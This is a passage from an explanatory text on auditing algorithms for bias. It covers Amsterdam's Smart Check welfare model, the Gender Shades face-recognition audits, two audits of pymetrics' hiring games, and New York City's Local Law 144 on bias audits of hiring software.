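4. Retrain the model several times and repeat these measurements on each version.
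5. Run the new model on current applications before it affects anyone, then keep checking a random sample of its rejections once it does.

The last check is often the hardest to arrange. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, points out that there is little evidence on how public-sector AI systems behave once in use. A Dutch welfare project is a useful exception because the city tested its bias correction on live applications and let outsiders examine the results.

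### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. Investigations can involve bank statements, interviews and home visits, and more than half of those into new applications found nothing wrong. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and be right more often. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project. MIT Technology Review investigated it with the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, and the Pulitzer Center republished the article.

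The model learned from 3,400 past investigations and used 15 features, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits. It left out gender, nationality and, eventually, age. The city would investigate anyone to whom the model gave a risk score above 0.56. According to *Researchworthiness*, the system's official public entry in the Algorithm Register, staff would check each flag and make the final decision on benefits.

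In late 2021 the city presented the plan to its Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 people that included welfare recipients and their advocates. The council's comments led the developers to drop some variables, including age. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop altogether, but the city went ahead. The council had argued that the experiment threatened citizens' fundamental rights, and that searching everyone's data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

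Amsterdam first tested its welfare fraud model on past applications, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants on four measures of fairness.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all applicants in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
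| Wrong flags, as a share of applicants who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag a non-Dutch applicant than a Dutch one. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The last row of the table shows the opposite pattern for nationality, since flags on Dutch applicants were more often mistaken. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

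The developers responded by reweighting the training data by nationality and label. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, they gave less weight to people with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one. They did the reverse among cases that had not deserved it. This almost eliminated the difference in how often Western and non-Western applicants were wrongly flagged. But the gap between the two groups widened in the share of flags that were mistaken. The disadvantage also grew for full-time parents, who were already more likely than others to be wrongly flagged. The city had not checked parents. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that reweighting for migration background might leave other groups, such as migrant women, worse off.

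The city then used the model on nearly 1,600 new applications in 2023. This time it was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) reports that the model passed its test phase after some adjustment but treated some groups disproportionately badly in real use. Lighthouse Reports also found that the model led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at choosing which applications to investigate.

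The city's project summary on openresearch.amsterdam is more favourable. It states that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer wrong flags, but that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. It gives no figures to support this. Comparing the two methods is also difficult because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model completely replaced the old method during the pilot. The journalists' evidence is also limited. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that European privacy law prevented the city from handing over applicants' records, so officials ran the journalists' tests themselves and returned only totals. The city also couldn't exactly reproduce some of its earlier results.

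"Inconclusive" may be a fair description of the bias results, because 1,600 applications is a small sample for measuring bias. If the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 16% of the time. If the rates had been 20% and 24.4%, it would do so about 3% of the time. A pilot this small could therefore have missed a real bias or suggested one that did not exist.

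Nobody has fully explained why the direction of the bias changed. The training data differed from the live applications in that more than half of the past cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of applicants. That could explain why the model flagged too many people, a problem that a higher cut-off would have reduced. It doesn't explain why the mistakes shifted towards women and Dutch nationals.

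In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not be sure that the model did not discriminate. The project manager had wanted about 12 more months to improve it, but the city council backed the decision the following April. The city estimates that it spent €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on the consulting firm Deloitte. It has gone back to relying on caseworkers, whose decisions were also biased in the city's own tests. It has postponed a promised report on that bias several times.

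## Arranging a third-party audit: the case of pymetrics

In a third-party audit, people who neither built nor use a system examine it. What they can conclude depends on the terms under which they work. Amsterdam let journalists test its welfare model, for example, but officials ran the tests and gave the journalists only totals. Two groups of researchers have examined the hiring company pymetrics' software under very different terms. In 2020, one group declared that the software had passed its audit. In 2026, the other reported adverse impact against Black applicants in about a tenth of the positions it could check. Both groups were probably right, because they had asked different questions and seen different data.

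### Payment, questions and publication

So far the supermarket's team has done an internal audit, examining its own screener. In an external audit, outsiders test a system with only the access that a customer or member of the public has. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, describes a cooperative audit, which falls between the two because the company gives outsiders access to its code, data or staff. The company and the auditors have to settle several things before the work starts.

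| Choice | What can go wrong | A safer arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The auditors soften their findings to get paid | Payment in advance, through a university or similar institution |
| Who sets the questions | The company picks questions it knows it can answer well | The auditors choose, after hearing from people the system affects |
| What access the auditors get | The company supplies its best model or cleanest data | The auditors draw their own random sample |
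| What they may publish | The public hears only about audits that went well | A right to publish everything except trade secrets, after a fixed delay for repairs |

Payment is the most awkward of these. An auditor who is waiting for a fee has a reason to please the company. But Wilson and colleagues argue that if only unpaid audits counted as objective, many academics and journalists could not afford to do them, and graduate students would end up working for nothing. If the company pays in advance, it can't withhold the fee when it dislikes the result, though the auditor may still hope for a second contract.

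Letting a company veto publication of its audit probably does more damage than letting it pay the auditor. Suppose ten companies commission honest audits and four fail. If those four suppress their results, the public sees only the six passes.

The questions an auditor is asked can decide the result before testing begins. The supermarket's early screener rejected everyone with a career break. If the supermarket had asked an auditor only about names, the report would have been accurate but found no problem. The panel that wrote the specification would have been a better source of questions, because past applicants had already complained about career breaks.

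### What each kind of access can show

Equally skilled auditors will reach different conclusions about data bias if they see different things.

| Access | What the auditors can check | What they still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box access (sending inputs and seeing outputs) | Whether outputs change with a personal attribute, and whether errors are more common for some groups | Whether the training data, the prompt or something else is the cause |
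| Code | Whether the model receives protected attributes, which records the software drops, and whether the company's bias test works as described | Whether the labels are fair or the records cover everyone |
| Training data | Group sizes, wrong labels and proxies | How much each fault matters, unless they can also retrain the model |
| Records of real decisions | Selection rates for actual applicants | Why the rates differ, and whether the rejected applicants were qualified |

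An auditor who read only the supermarket's code could confirm that the software hides names and job dates, but not whether the recruiters had been prejudiced, because their prejudice would be in the labels. An auditor who also had the old CVs and decisions could repeat the team's blind review of the labels, then retrain the screener on corrected labels to see whether the original ones had caused the gap.

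Outsiders can often run black-box tests without permission. Kim and Eisler (2026), in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, point out that researchers can measure an algorithm's biases under controlled conditions, whereas the causes of a human gatekeeper's decisions are opaque. They also count reproducible outputs as an advantage, but not every system produces them. In July 2026 Privacy International reported, in *Humanless Resources?*, on tests of two AI recruitment platforms in which the same algorithm gave identical CVs different scores on different attempts. Generic CVs written by AI also scored higher than CVs written by people, even though they lacked obvious information. The platforms offered little or no explanation of their scores. Outside testers can record such results but can't trace them to a dataset.

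### Face recognition and Gender Shades

The best-known audit done without the companies' help is *Gender Shades* (2018). The computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese service Face++ that guess from a photograph whether someone is a man or a woman. They first examined the collections of faces that developers used to measure accuracy. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one collection, IJB-A, and 86.2% of another, Adience. Darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of IJB-A, so errors on them had little effect on a program's overall score.

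Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own test set from photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. About 45% were women and 46% had darker skin. In a follow-up, *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested newer versions of the same three programs and added two from other companies. The table shows how often each program got a person's gender wrong.

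| Program | Lighter-skinned men, first audit | Darker-skinned women, first audit | Darker-skinned women, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | – | – | 31.4% |
| Kairos | – | – | 22.5% |

The companies in the first audit improved greatly within about a year, while the two newly audited companies made errors at roughly the old rates. Public criticism may well have prompted the improvement, although nobody can say what the companies would have done without it. They also knew by then what kind of photographs the auditors used, so some of the improvement could be specific to that test.

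The auditors never saw the training data, so neither audit could show that it had caused the errors. Microsoft said in 2018 that it had expanded its training data, which fits that explanation, but it had also changed the classifier.

IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition in 2020, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would withdraw its tool for guessing gender. Police forces and others still use programs that try to identify people, which is a different task with its own errors. These programs can still treat groups very differently, years after the first audits made the problem famous. In British government tests made public in December 2025, a program that police used to search custody photographs had a false match rate of 9.9% for Black women and 0.04% for white people at one setting.

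### How pymetrics built its models

Applicants for a job at one of pymetrics' clients play short online games instead of sending in a CV for the software to read. The twelve core games come from psychological studies and measure traits such as willingness to take risks. In the version that Wilson and colleagues examined, they produced 64 features for each player. The company built a separate model for each client's job in roughly these steps:

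1. The employer chose successful current employees in that job, usually 50 to 100 of them, and had them play the games. They formed the training group.
2. pymetrics drew a comparison group from its database of past players, to resemble the people likely to apply.
3. The software trained a model to tell the two groups apart. The model in effect learned to predict the label "plays like our successful staff".
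4. The company ran the model on a test group of more than 10,000 past players who had stated their race and sex, with equal proportions from each group. It calculated impact ratios for this group.
5. If a ratio fell below 0.8, the software looked for a less biased combination of features. If it found no acceptable model, the company could go back to the employer and reconsider which employees to use. Otherwise it released the best model that passed.

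pymetrics usually sorted applicants into tiers for its clients. Those below the 50th percentile were "not recommended", those between the 50th and 70th were "recommended", and the rest were "highly recommended". pymetrics tested the ratio at both cut-offs, since the result can differ between them.

Data bias can enter this design through the training group and the test group. The training group is small and reflects the employer's past hiring. If most of an employer's successful analysts are white, the model may learn habits of play that are more common among white people and have nothing to do with analysis. The test in step 4 is meant to catch such a model, but it is reliable only if the test group plays much as the real applicants will. A balanced test group includes enough people of each race to compare, but they may differ in education, work experience or reasons for applying from the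 people who later apply to a particular bank.

### The 2020 audit

In March 2020 pymetrics and Northeastern University signed a contract for a cooperative audit, which a team from the university carried out that summer. pymetrics paid in full, through a grant to the university, before it saw any findings. The auditors published the contract and the budget. They kept the final say over what they wrote, but agreed to keep code, data and internal manuals confidential and to give pymetrics 30 days to fix any problem before they discussed it publicly. They also kept their tests secret, and asked for extra data or technical help without explaining why they needed it.

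pymetrics gave them a day of briefings, internal documents and eight of the files in which its data scientists build models. One file was a blank template. Six came from recent projects, of which pymetrics had picked five at random and one because the client had asked for extensive changes to the bias test. The eighth came with the data for a complete project, and the auditors spent most of their time on it. They worked through five questions.

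| Question | Finding |
|---|---|
| Does the code apply the four-fifths rule correctly to two sexes and five racial and ethnic groups? | Yes |
| Do the models receive race or sex as an input? | No |
| Can biased training data get past the bias test? | Not in the auditors' attempts |
| Can a careless or dishonest employee release an unfair model? | It would be difficult, because of manual reviews |
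| Do assumptions made in cleaning the data distort the bias test? | Not enough to matter |

For the third question, the auditors acted as a dishonest employer and manipulated the training group's game results. With some of the manipulated data, the software could not find a model that passed the test, so it stopped. In other cases it removed the bias, and it never let through a model that had failed the test.

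The protection against employees was weaker, because the software did not stop a data scientist from uploading a model without running the test. pymetrics relied instead on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist. The auditors thought these checks offered reasonable assurance.

The last question was about missing data from players who had skipped part of a game. The software filled each gap with the median result for that feature. Some racial groups had more gaps than others, and groups often played differently, so the filled-in values could have made the bias test misleading. The auditors reran the test using several other ways of filling the gaps. The company's model still passed the four-fifths rule at cut-offs up to the 80th percentile.

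The auditors concluded that pymetrics had passed, and they listed what they had not examined. They had agreed in advance not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule or the list of groups, and not to look at combinations such as Black women. They also did not check whether the games measure anything that matters in a job, or review the company's yearly checks on models already in use. The audit therefore covered the test a model had to pass before release, but not the decisions the model made afterwards.

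Even within that scope, the auditors could not establish whether the test group resembled real applicants. Its members had come to pymetrics through jobs its earlier clients were filling, and had chosen to answer an optional survey about their race and sex. The auditors thought the yearly checks were a reasonable safeguard against a mismatch, but they had not examined those checks.

Four of the published paper's eight authors worked at pymetrics, although the paper states that they did not alter the methods or results. The auditors also wrote a separate report and, at the company's request, removed the explanation of how pymetrics trains its models from the public version. That report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, confirms that the process results in models that "conform to the four-fifths rule", but this refers to the company's test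 group. Frida Polli of pymetrics described the audit even more broadly. According to *Taming the wild west of AI-based hiring*, on the news site Axios, she said the company had hired the Northeastern team to make sure its tests did not have a disparate impact by race or gender. An employer could easily take this to mean that someone had checked what happened to real applicants.

### Four million real applications

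*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines the scores of real applicants, covering 4,197,168 applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. pymetrics supplied the scores, and the researchers chose their own analysis. The company could review the paper for 30 days before publication and ask them to delete confidential information, but it could not veto the findings.

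Researchers at pymetrics had already published selection rates pooled across all its clients' positions and found no gap large enough to attract scrutiny under US guidelines. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they pooled the applications. The model recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90.

They then analysed each position separately, in line with the federal guidelines. They counted a position as having adverse impact if a group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction for the number of positions. Only about 40% of applicants stated their race, so they could not make every comparison for every position.

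| Group | Share recommended, all positions pooled | Positions with adverse impact against the group | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 47 of 883 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 82 of 772 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 6 of 748 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 4 of 877 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

Black applicants submitted 39,986 applications for the 82 positions. The models would have recommended another 11,513 of these applications if they had recommended Black applicants at the same rate as the most favoured group.

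The simplest way for pooling to hide a disparity is for two jobs to have opposite ones. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the researchers, uses the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs. With 100 applicants from each group for each job, the figures might look like this:

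| Job | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 60% | 40% | 0.67 |
| Warehouse | 40% | 60% | 0.67 |
| Both together | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |

Each job fails the four-fifths rule by a wide margin, but the total looks perfectly equal.

The real data don't seem to follow this pattern closely, because very few positions had adverse impact against white applicants. Dilution probably explains more. Suppose ten positions have equal numbers of applicants, and each has a selection rate of 60% for white applicants. The rate for Black applicants is 57% at nine of the positions and 36% at the tenth. The pooled rate for Black applicants is then 54.9% and the impact ratio is 0.92, but the ratio at the tenth position is 0.60, and fairness at the other nine doesn't help the people who applied there.

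Pooling positions can also produce a gap between groups when no single position has one. If a warehouse accepts 80% of applicants from every group and a bank accepts 20%, a group that mostly applies to the bank will have a much lower pooled acceptance rate than one that mostly applies to the warehouse. An auditor should check each position separately first, even when the pooled figures show a gap.

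The study also covers combinations of race and sex, which the 2020 audit left out. Of the applications that Black women submitted, 43.8% went to positions with adverse impact against Black women; the figure for Black men was 35.4%. Both are higher than the 25.9% for Black applicants as a whole, partly because the comparison includes more groups. With more groups, the highest selection rate tends to rise, so the other groups are more likely to fall below four-fifths of it.

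Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% received no recommendation. If the four decisions were unrelated, the average rejection rate of 42% would mean that only about 3% of these applicants were rejected all four times. But the employers used models from the same supplier, and applicants could take the games only once every 330 days, so the same gameplay could lead to rejection by several employers. To check whether any applicant would be rejected by every model, the researchers had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 models. Every applicant received a recommendation from at least 52 of them. An audit of one model at a time can't detect this kind of repeated rejection.

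### Why models that passed had unequal results

The paper supports the view that pooling hid differences between positions, which would explain the conflict with the earlier analysis. It doesn't establish why those differences arose, and Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told Smith (2026), in *Q&A*, that they had no causal evidence. She guesses that some behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. For example, one game measures willingness to take risks by having players inflate balloons, and a person close to poverty may have learned to be more cautious than someone who has always been comfortable. She also suspects that the employees in the training groups were not very diverse, but the researchers had no data on them.

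Neither guess explains how a model could pass the bias test before release and fail it afterwards. The test group, which Wilson and colleagues had doubts about, is an obvious possible cause, since a model can treat groups equally among 10,000 past players but unequally among the people who apply to one engineering firm. Changes that clients requested to the bias test are another. Choosing between these explanations would require data on the training group, the test group and the real applicants for the same position.

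Some of the 82 cases may also be less serious than they look. The significance test shows whether a gap is larger than zero, not whether the true ratio is below 0.8. By chance, a model with a true ratio of 0.83 could score below 0.8, and one with a true ratio of 0.77 could score above it. Bommasani and colleagues still expect that they have underestimated the total, because so many applicants did not state their race.

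Adverse impact doesn't prove that an employer broke the law, because the employer may be able to justify the test. The researchers had no data on how well applicants would have done the jobs, how accurate the models were, or whom the employers finally hired. Many of the applicants lived outside the United States, where US employment law may not apply.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, reports that Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment. The company deserves credit for sharing data that most of its competitors keep secret. The researchers worry that their findings will discourage others from doing the same, and suggest that lawmakers consider requiring companies to give researchers access.

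### Narrow questions

The Northeastern auditors answered their questions correctly, but their audit could still have misled employers. Bana told Smith that people who read that a product "has been audited" tend to take the finding at face value. She herself had expected pymetrics' algorithms to be an example of best practice.

Auditors can reasonably reply that every audit needs limits. A team of computer scientists can't also judge whether a balloon game predicts success in banking. Wilson and colleagues credit much of the audit's success to pymetrics having already written down practices that outsiders could check. If the auditors had asked a vaguer question, such as whether the product is fair, they would have reached a less precise answer.

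The reply justifies asking narrow questions, but not reporting the answers under broad headlines. A company that advertises an audit should print, next to the result, what the auditors left out. At least one question should also concern what happened to real people. For the supermarket, that question could be "Among last year's qualified applicants for each type of traineeship, which groups did the screener wrongly reject most often?"

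### A threshold that developers train for

Federal agencies first used the four-fifths rule to decide which employers to examine more closely. Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, object to using it as a target when building a model. Developers who find a gap typically remove the features that contribute to it, rebuild the model and repeat until it passes. A ratio above 0.8 is then not very informative, because the developers would have kept going until they got one, and they may never have learned why the gap arose.

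A model can also pass while choosing the wrong people from one group. The invented employer's single cut-off passed even though it rejected a fifth of group B's qualified members.

Raghavan and Kim would have auditors report several other measures alongside the selection rates:

- Predictive validity is how well the model's predictions match the labels overall.
- Differential validity is the difference in that accuracy between groups. It would expose a model that chose well from one group and at random from another.
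- Subgroup calibration is whether the same score means the same thing for each group. If 70% of men who score 80 turn out to be good employees but 85% of women with that score do, the model underrates women.

All three rely on labels, so a model that reproduced biased labels could do very well on them. Selection rates don't depend on labels, so they would still reveal the gap. Raghavan and Kim would therefore keep tests of selection rates as part of an audit. They add that such tests can push companies to look for an equally accurate model with less unequal selection rates, and that researchers often find one exists.

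An audit's timing also affects which measures are available. Developers have labels before release but must guess who will apply. Once the model is in use, they know who applied but not how the rejected applicants would have performed. Auditing at both stages helps, and an employer can fill in some of the missing labels afterwards. Bana advises letting a random subset of applicants through the first stage to see how they do, HR Dive reports. The supermarket's blind review of a random tenth of its rejected CVs serves a similar purpose and costs less, though a reviewer's opinion of a CV is weaker evidence than a year's work.

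### Tuning a system to the audit

A company that knows how an audit works can prepare for it, most easily by adjusting the test data. Suppose a model accepts 70% of qualified people and 20% of unqualified people, whatever their group. A test set has 1,000 members of group A, 500 of them qualified, and 1,000 members of group B, 300 of them qualified. The model accepts 45% of A and 35% of B, an impact ratio of 0.78. If the company adds 100 qualified members of B to the test set, the model accepts 38% of B and the ratio rises to 0.85, even though the model and the people who will apply are the same as before.

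Raghavan and Kim warn of this incentive. A company can also use a smaller test set, so that fewer gaps reach statistical significance. Raghavan and Kim considered whether a regulator could hold one set of test data for everybody, but found it impractical because each product needs its own kind of input, and video interviews, for example, can't be used to test a program that scores games.

Other kinds of tuning are harder to spot, such as showing the auditors a cleaner version of the system than the one the company sells. The Northeastern team kept its tests secret and watched a data scientist build and release a model, to confirm that the files they had matched the real process. They still had to assume that pymetrics was acting in good faith, and pymetrics drew the random sample of projects itself. A safer contract would let the auditors draw the sample from a full list of models in use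 and compare the sample's results with the applicants' records.

Companies would have a stronger motive to tune their models to pass an audit if passing protected them from lawsuits. Raghavan and Kim argue that it never should. Without that protection, a company that games an audit can still be sued for what its model does to applicants.

### Standards for auditors

In most places, people can call themselves algorithm auditors without a licence, and auditors have no generally accepted set of tests. The international standard ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) sets requirements for organisations that certify how companies manage AI. These certificates cover a company's procedures, so a certified company could still sell a biased model.

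Raghavan and Kim doubt that audits can be fully standardised, because companies and their uses of AI differ too much. They would at least require companies to document and disclose the choices behind an audit, such as who counted as an applicant, which cut-off the auditors tested and which outcomes they reported. In the pymetrics case, an employer would have learned much more from a line stating whether a figure came from the test group, all real applicants pooled or the applicants for one position than from the word "passed".

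## Audits required by law: New York City's rule and what followed

pymetrics volunteered for its 2020 audit and settled the questions with its auditors. Employers in New York City have had less choice since 5 July 2023, when the city began to enforce Local Law 144. The law bars them from using certain hiring software unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and they have published a summary of the results. No other jurisdiction had required bias audits of commercial algorithms before, according to Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*.

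### What the law requires

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to score, rank or sort job applicants or employees up for promotion. It applies only if the software "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits this to cases where the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way.

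If the supermarket chain were hiring for an office in New York City, the rule would cover its screener, because the screener's score alone determines which CVs recruiters read. But if recruiters read every CV and gave the score the same weight as work experience, the chain could use the screener without an audit.

The auditor must compare the sexes, seven racial and ethnic groups, and combinations such as Asian women. The law doesn't require comparisons by age or disability. For software that selects people or sorts them into categories, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate. For software that gives scores, the auditor calculates each group's "scoring rate", the share of its members who score above the median for all applicants. In both cases, a group's impact ratio is its rate divided by the highest group's rate.

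The rule illustrates this with software that scores applicants for "culture fit". These are four of the 14 combined groups in the example.

| Group | Applicants | Scoring rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic men | 16 | 75% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 20 | 50% | 0.67 |
| White men | 20 | 35% | 0.47 |
| Asian women | 12 | 25% | 0.33 |

An employer with these results could keep using the software, because Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that the law requires no particular action after a bad result, though other anti-discrimination laws still apply.

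In a small group, a single selection can change the ratio a lot. In the rule's other example, which has about 2,600 applicants, the only combined group with a ratio below 0.8 is Native American women, at 0.789. The software selected seven of the 17, and selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. An auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as these women do. The employer must still publish the group's size and selection rate, so readers can calculate the ratio themselves.

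Using the median is a more serious weakness, because an employer may set its cut-off much higher. The supermarket's relabelled screener, for example, gives men an average score of 60 and women 58, with a standard deviation of 10. With equal numbers of men and women, the median is 59. About 54% of men and 46% of women score above it, so the published ratio would be 0.85. But the chain passes only the top fifth of CVs to its recruiters. That cut-off lets through 22.8% of men and 17.2% of women, a ratio of about 0.75. If the software produced only scores and the chain applied the cut-off itself, the required calculation would understate the gap applicants face.

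The published summary must give the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, their rates and impact ratios, and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. It must also state when the employer began using the software. At least ten business days before using the software on applicants who live in the city, employers must notify them. The notice must explain how to ask for another selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

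### Silence or exemption

Wright and colleagues had 155 students, acting as job seekers, search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). An employer with no audit report on its website may be breaking the law, but it may also not use such software, have decided that its software falls outside the law, be waiting for an auditor, or have hidden the report where few visitors would find it. Outsiders can't tell which, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

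Employers judge for themselves whether New York City's law applies to them. Two companies can use the same model and have different duties, because those duties depend on how much weight each company gives the score, and only the company knows that. Nobody has a formal way to challenge an employer's decision that it is exempt.

An employer whose audit goes badly also has a financial reason to keep it private. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation that lasted all year would cost at most $547,500. A discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and a published impact ratio of 0.6 would be useful evidence for the plaintiffs.

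This may be why the published results look so good. Wright and colleagues found that 96% of the impact ratios in the reports they collected were above 0.8. The figure covers only employers who chose to publish, so it can't be extended to the rest.

### What the published audits contain

The city keeps no central collection of audits. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours looking for them and found 116, in 44 reports from 31 organisations, which were all they knew of from July 2023 to early November 2024. Some employers had overwritten an old report by posting the new one at the same web address. Of 25 reports from 2023, only 13 were followed by a new one in 2024, although the law requires a new audit every year for software still in use.

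More than half of the audits (53%) contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is consistent with the 96% that Wright and colleagues reported, because an audit contains many ratios. If an audit had 20 ratios and each had a 4% chance of falling below 0.8, the chance of at least one low ratio would be 56%. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined, not by sex alone.

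Some of the audits were careless. In 54% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible under the city's definition because each group's rate is divided by the highest group's rate. The auditors had apparently disagreed about which groups to count when looking for the highest. In 62% of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues couldn't identify which jobs employers used the software for.

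A reader often can't tell whose applicants an audit describes either. Employers who use the same software may share an audit based on their combined records, even if they hire for different jobs. Pooling the records can hide large gaps, as it did at pymetrics. An employer that has not yet used the software may rely entirely on data about other companies' applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found identical results in reports that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had posted about software from the vendor HireVue, and concluded that the reports probably drew on the same analyses.

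If there are too few records of the software's real use for a statistically significant audit, an auditor may also use "test data", which means any other data. The city has not defined statistical significance or set any standard for test data. About 16% of the reports used test data. In at least one, the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function. If every group's scores come from the same random function, the impact ratios will be close to 1 however biased the software is. Another set of test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

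The city's FAQ also says that employers who don't ask applicants about race or sex can use test data for the audit. An employer can therefore avoid an audit of its real decisions by not collecting the information the audit would need.

### How missing answers change the result

In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. Several audits had more applicants with missing information than without. Auditors must leave these applicants out of the calculation and report how many there were. The city does not let auditors guess the missing information, which avoids the errors that guessing introduces but leaves the data incomplete.

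Suppose software selects 500 of 1,000 men, 420 of 1,000 women, and 60 of 300 people whose sex nobody recorded.

| Assumption about the 300 | Men's selection rate | Women's selection rate | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as the rule requires | 50.0% | 42.0% | 0.84 |
| All women | 50.0% | 36.9% | 0.74 |
| All men | 43.1% | 42.0% | 0.98 |

The published ratio of 0.84 is above the four-fifths threshold, but the true ratio could be below it. The 300 are unlikely to be all women, but there is no good reason to assume they split evenly.

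A reader of the published summary knows even less, because the rule requires employers to state how many people have missing information but not how many of them the software selected. Gerchick and colleagues therefore used the widest possible range for each group:

selected ÷ (applicants + x) ≤ true selection rate ≤ (selected + x) ÷ (applicants + x)

Here x is the number of people with missing information, all of whom might belong to the group. For the women in the example, the lower limit is 420 ÷ 1,300, or 32.3%, and the upper limit is 720 ÷ 1,300, or 55.4%. If men's selection rate stays at 50%, women's true rate could be from 0.65 to 1.11 times men's.

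When Gerchick and colleagues applied this to the real audits, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8, though they accept that the assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that the people with missing information had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the figure fell to 28%, which still means that many results that appear to pass the test might fail it.

### What the ratios leave out about the training data

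In the law, "historical data" means records of the software's past decisions about applicants, not the data used to train the model. None of the required calculations uses the training data.

A ratio of 0.84 for women could come from prejudiced labels, a shortage of women in the training set, a penalty for career breaks, or a real difference in qualifications among that year's applicants. A real difference in qualifications might require no change to the model. A ratio of 1.0 doesn't prove the data are good either, as the example of the invented employer's single cut-off showed.

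The calculations the city requires are a minimum, so an auditor may also examine the training data. But most employers rent their software, and Wright and colleagues note that neither the employer nor its auditor usually has direct access to the vendor's training data. The law requires employers, not vendors, to arrange audits. An employer that discovers a bad ratio can stop using the software or complain to the vendor, but it can seldom find the fault itself.

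### Weak enforcement, and a change of leadership

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and found that enforcement ineffective. The city had mostly waited for complaints and received very few. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline to complain about hiring software, 75% of the calls never reached the right department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The helpline told one caller to take the complaint to the employer, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

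The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and how companies had posted the results. The city had not investigated these potential violations, but the department's lower count is not very reassuring, because the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

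Researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled lists of employers that had already published audits, and all 32 companies came from those lists. The review therefore could not have covered any employer that had published no audit.

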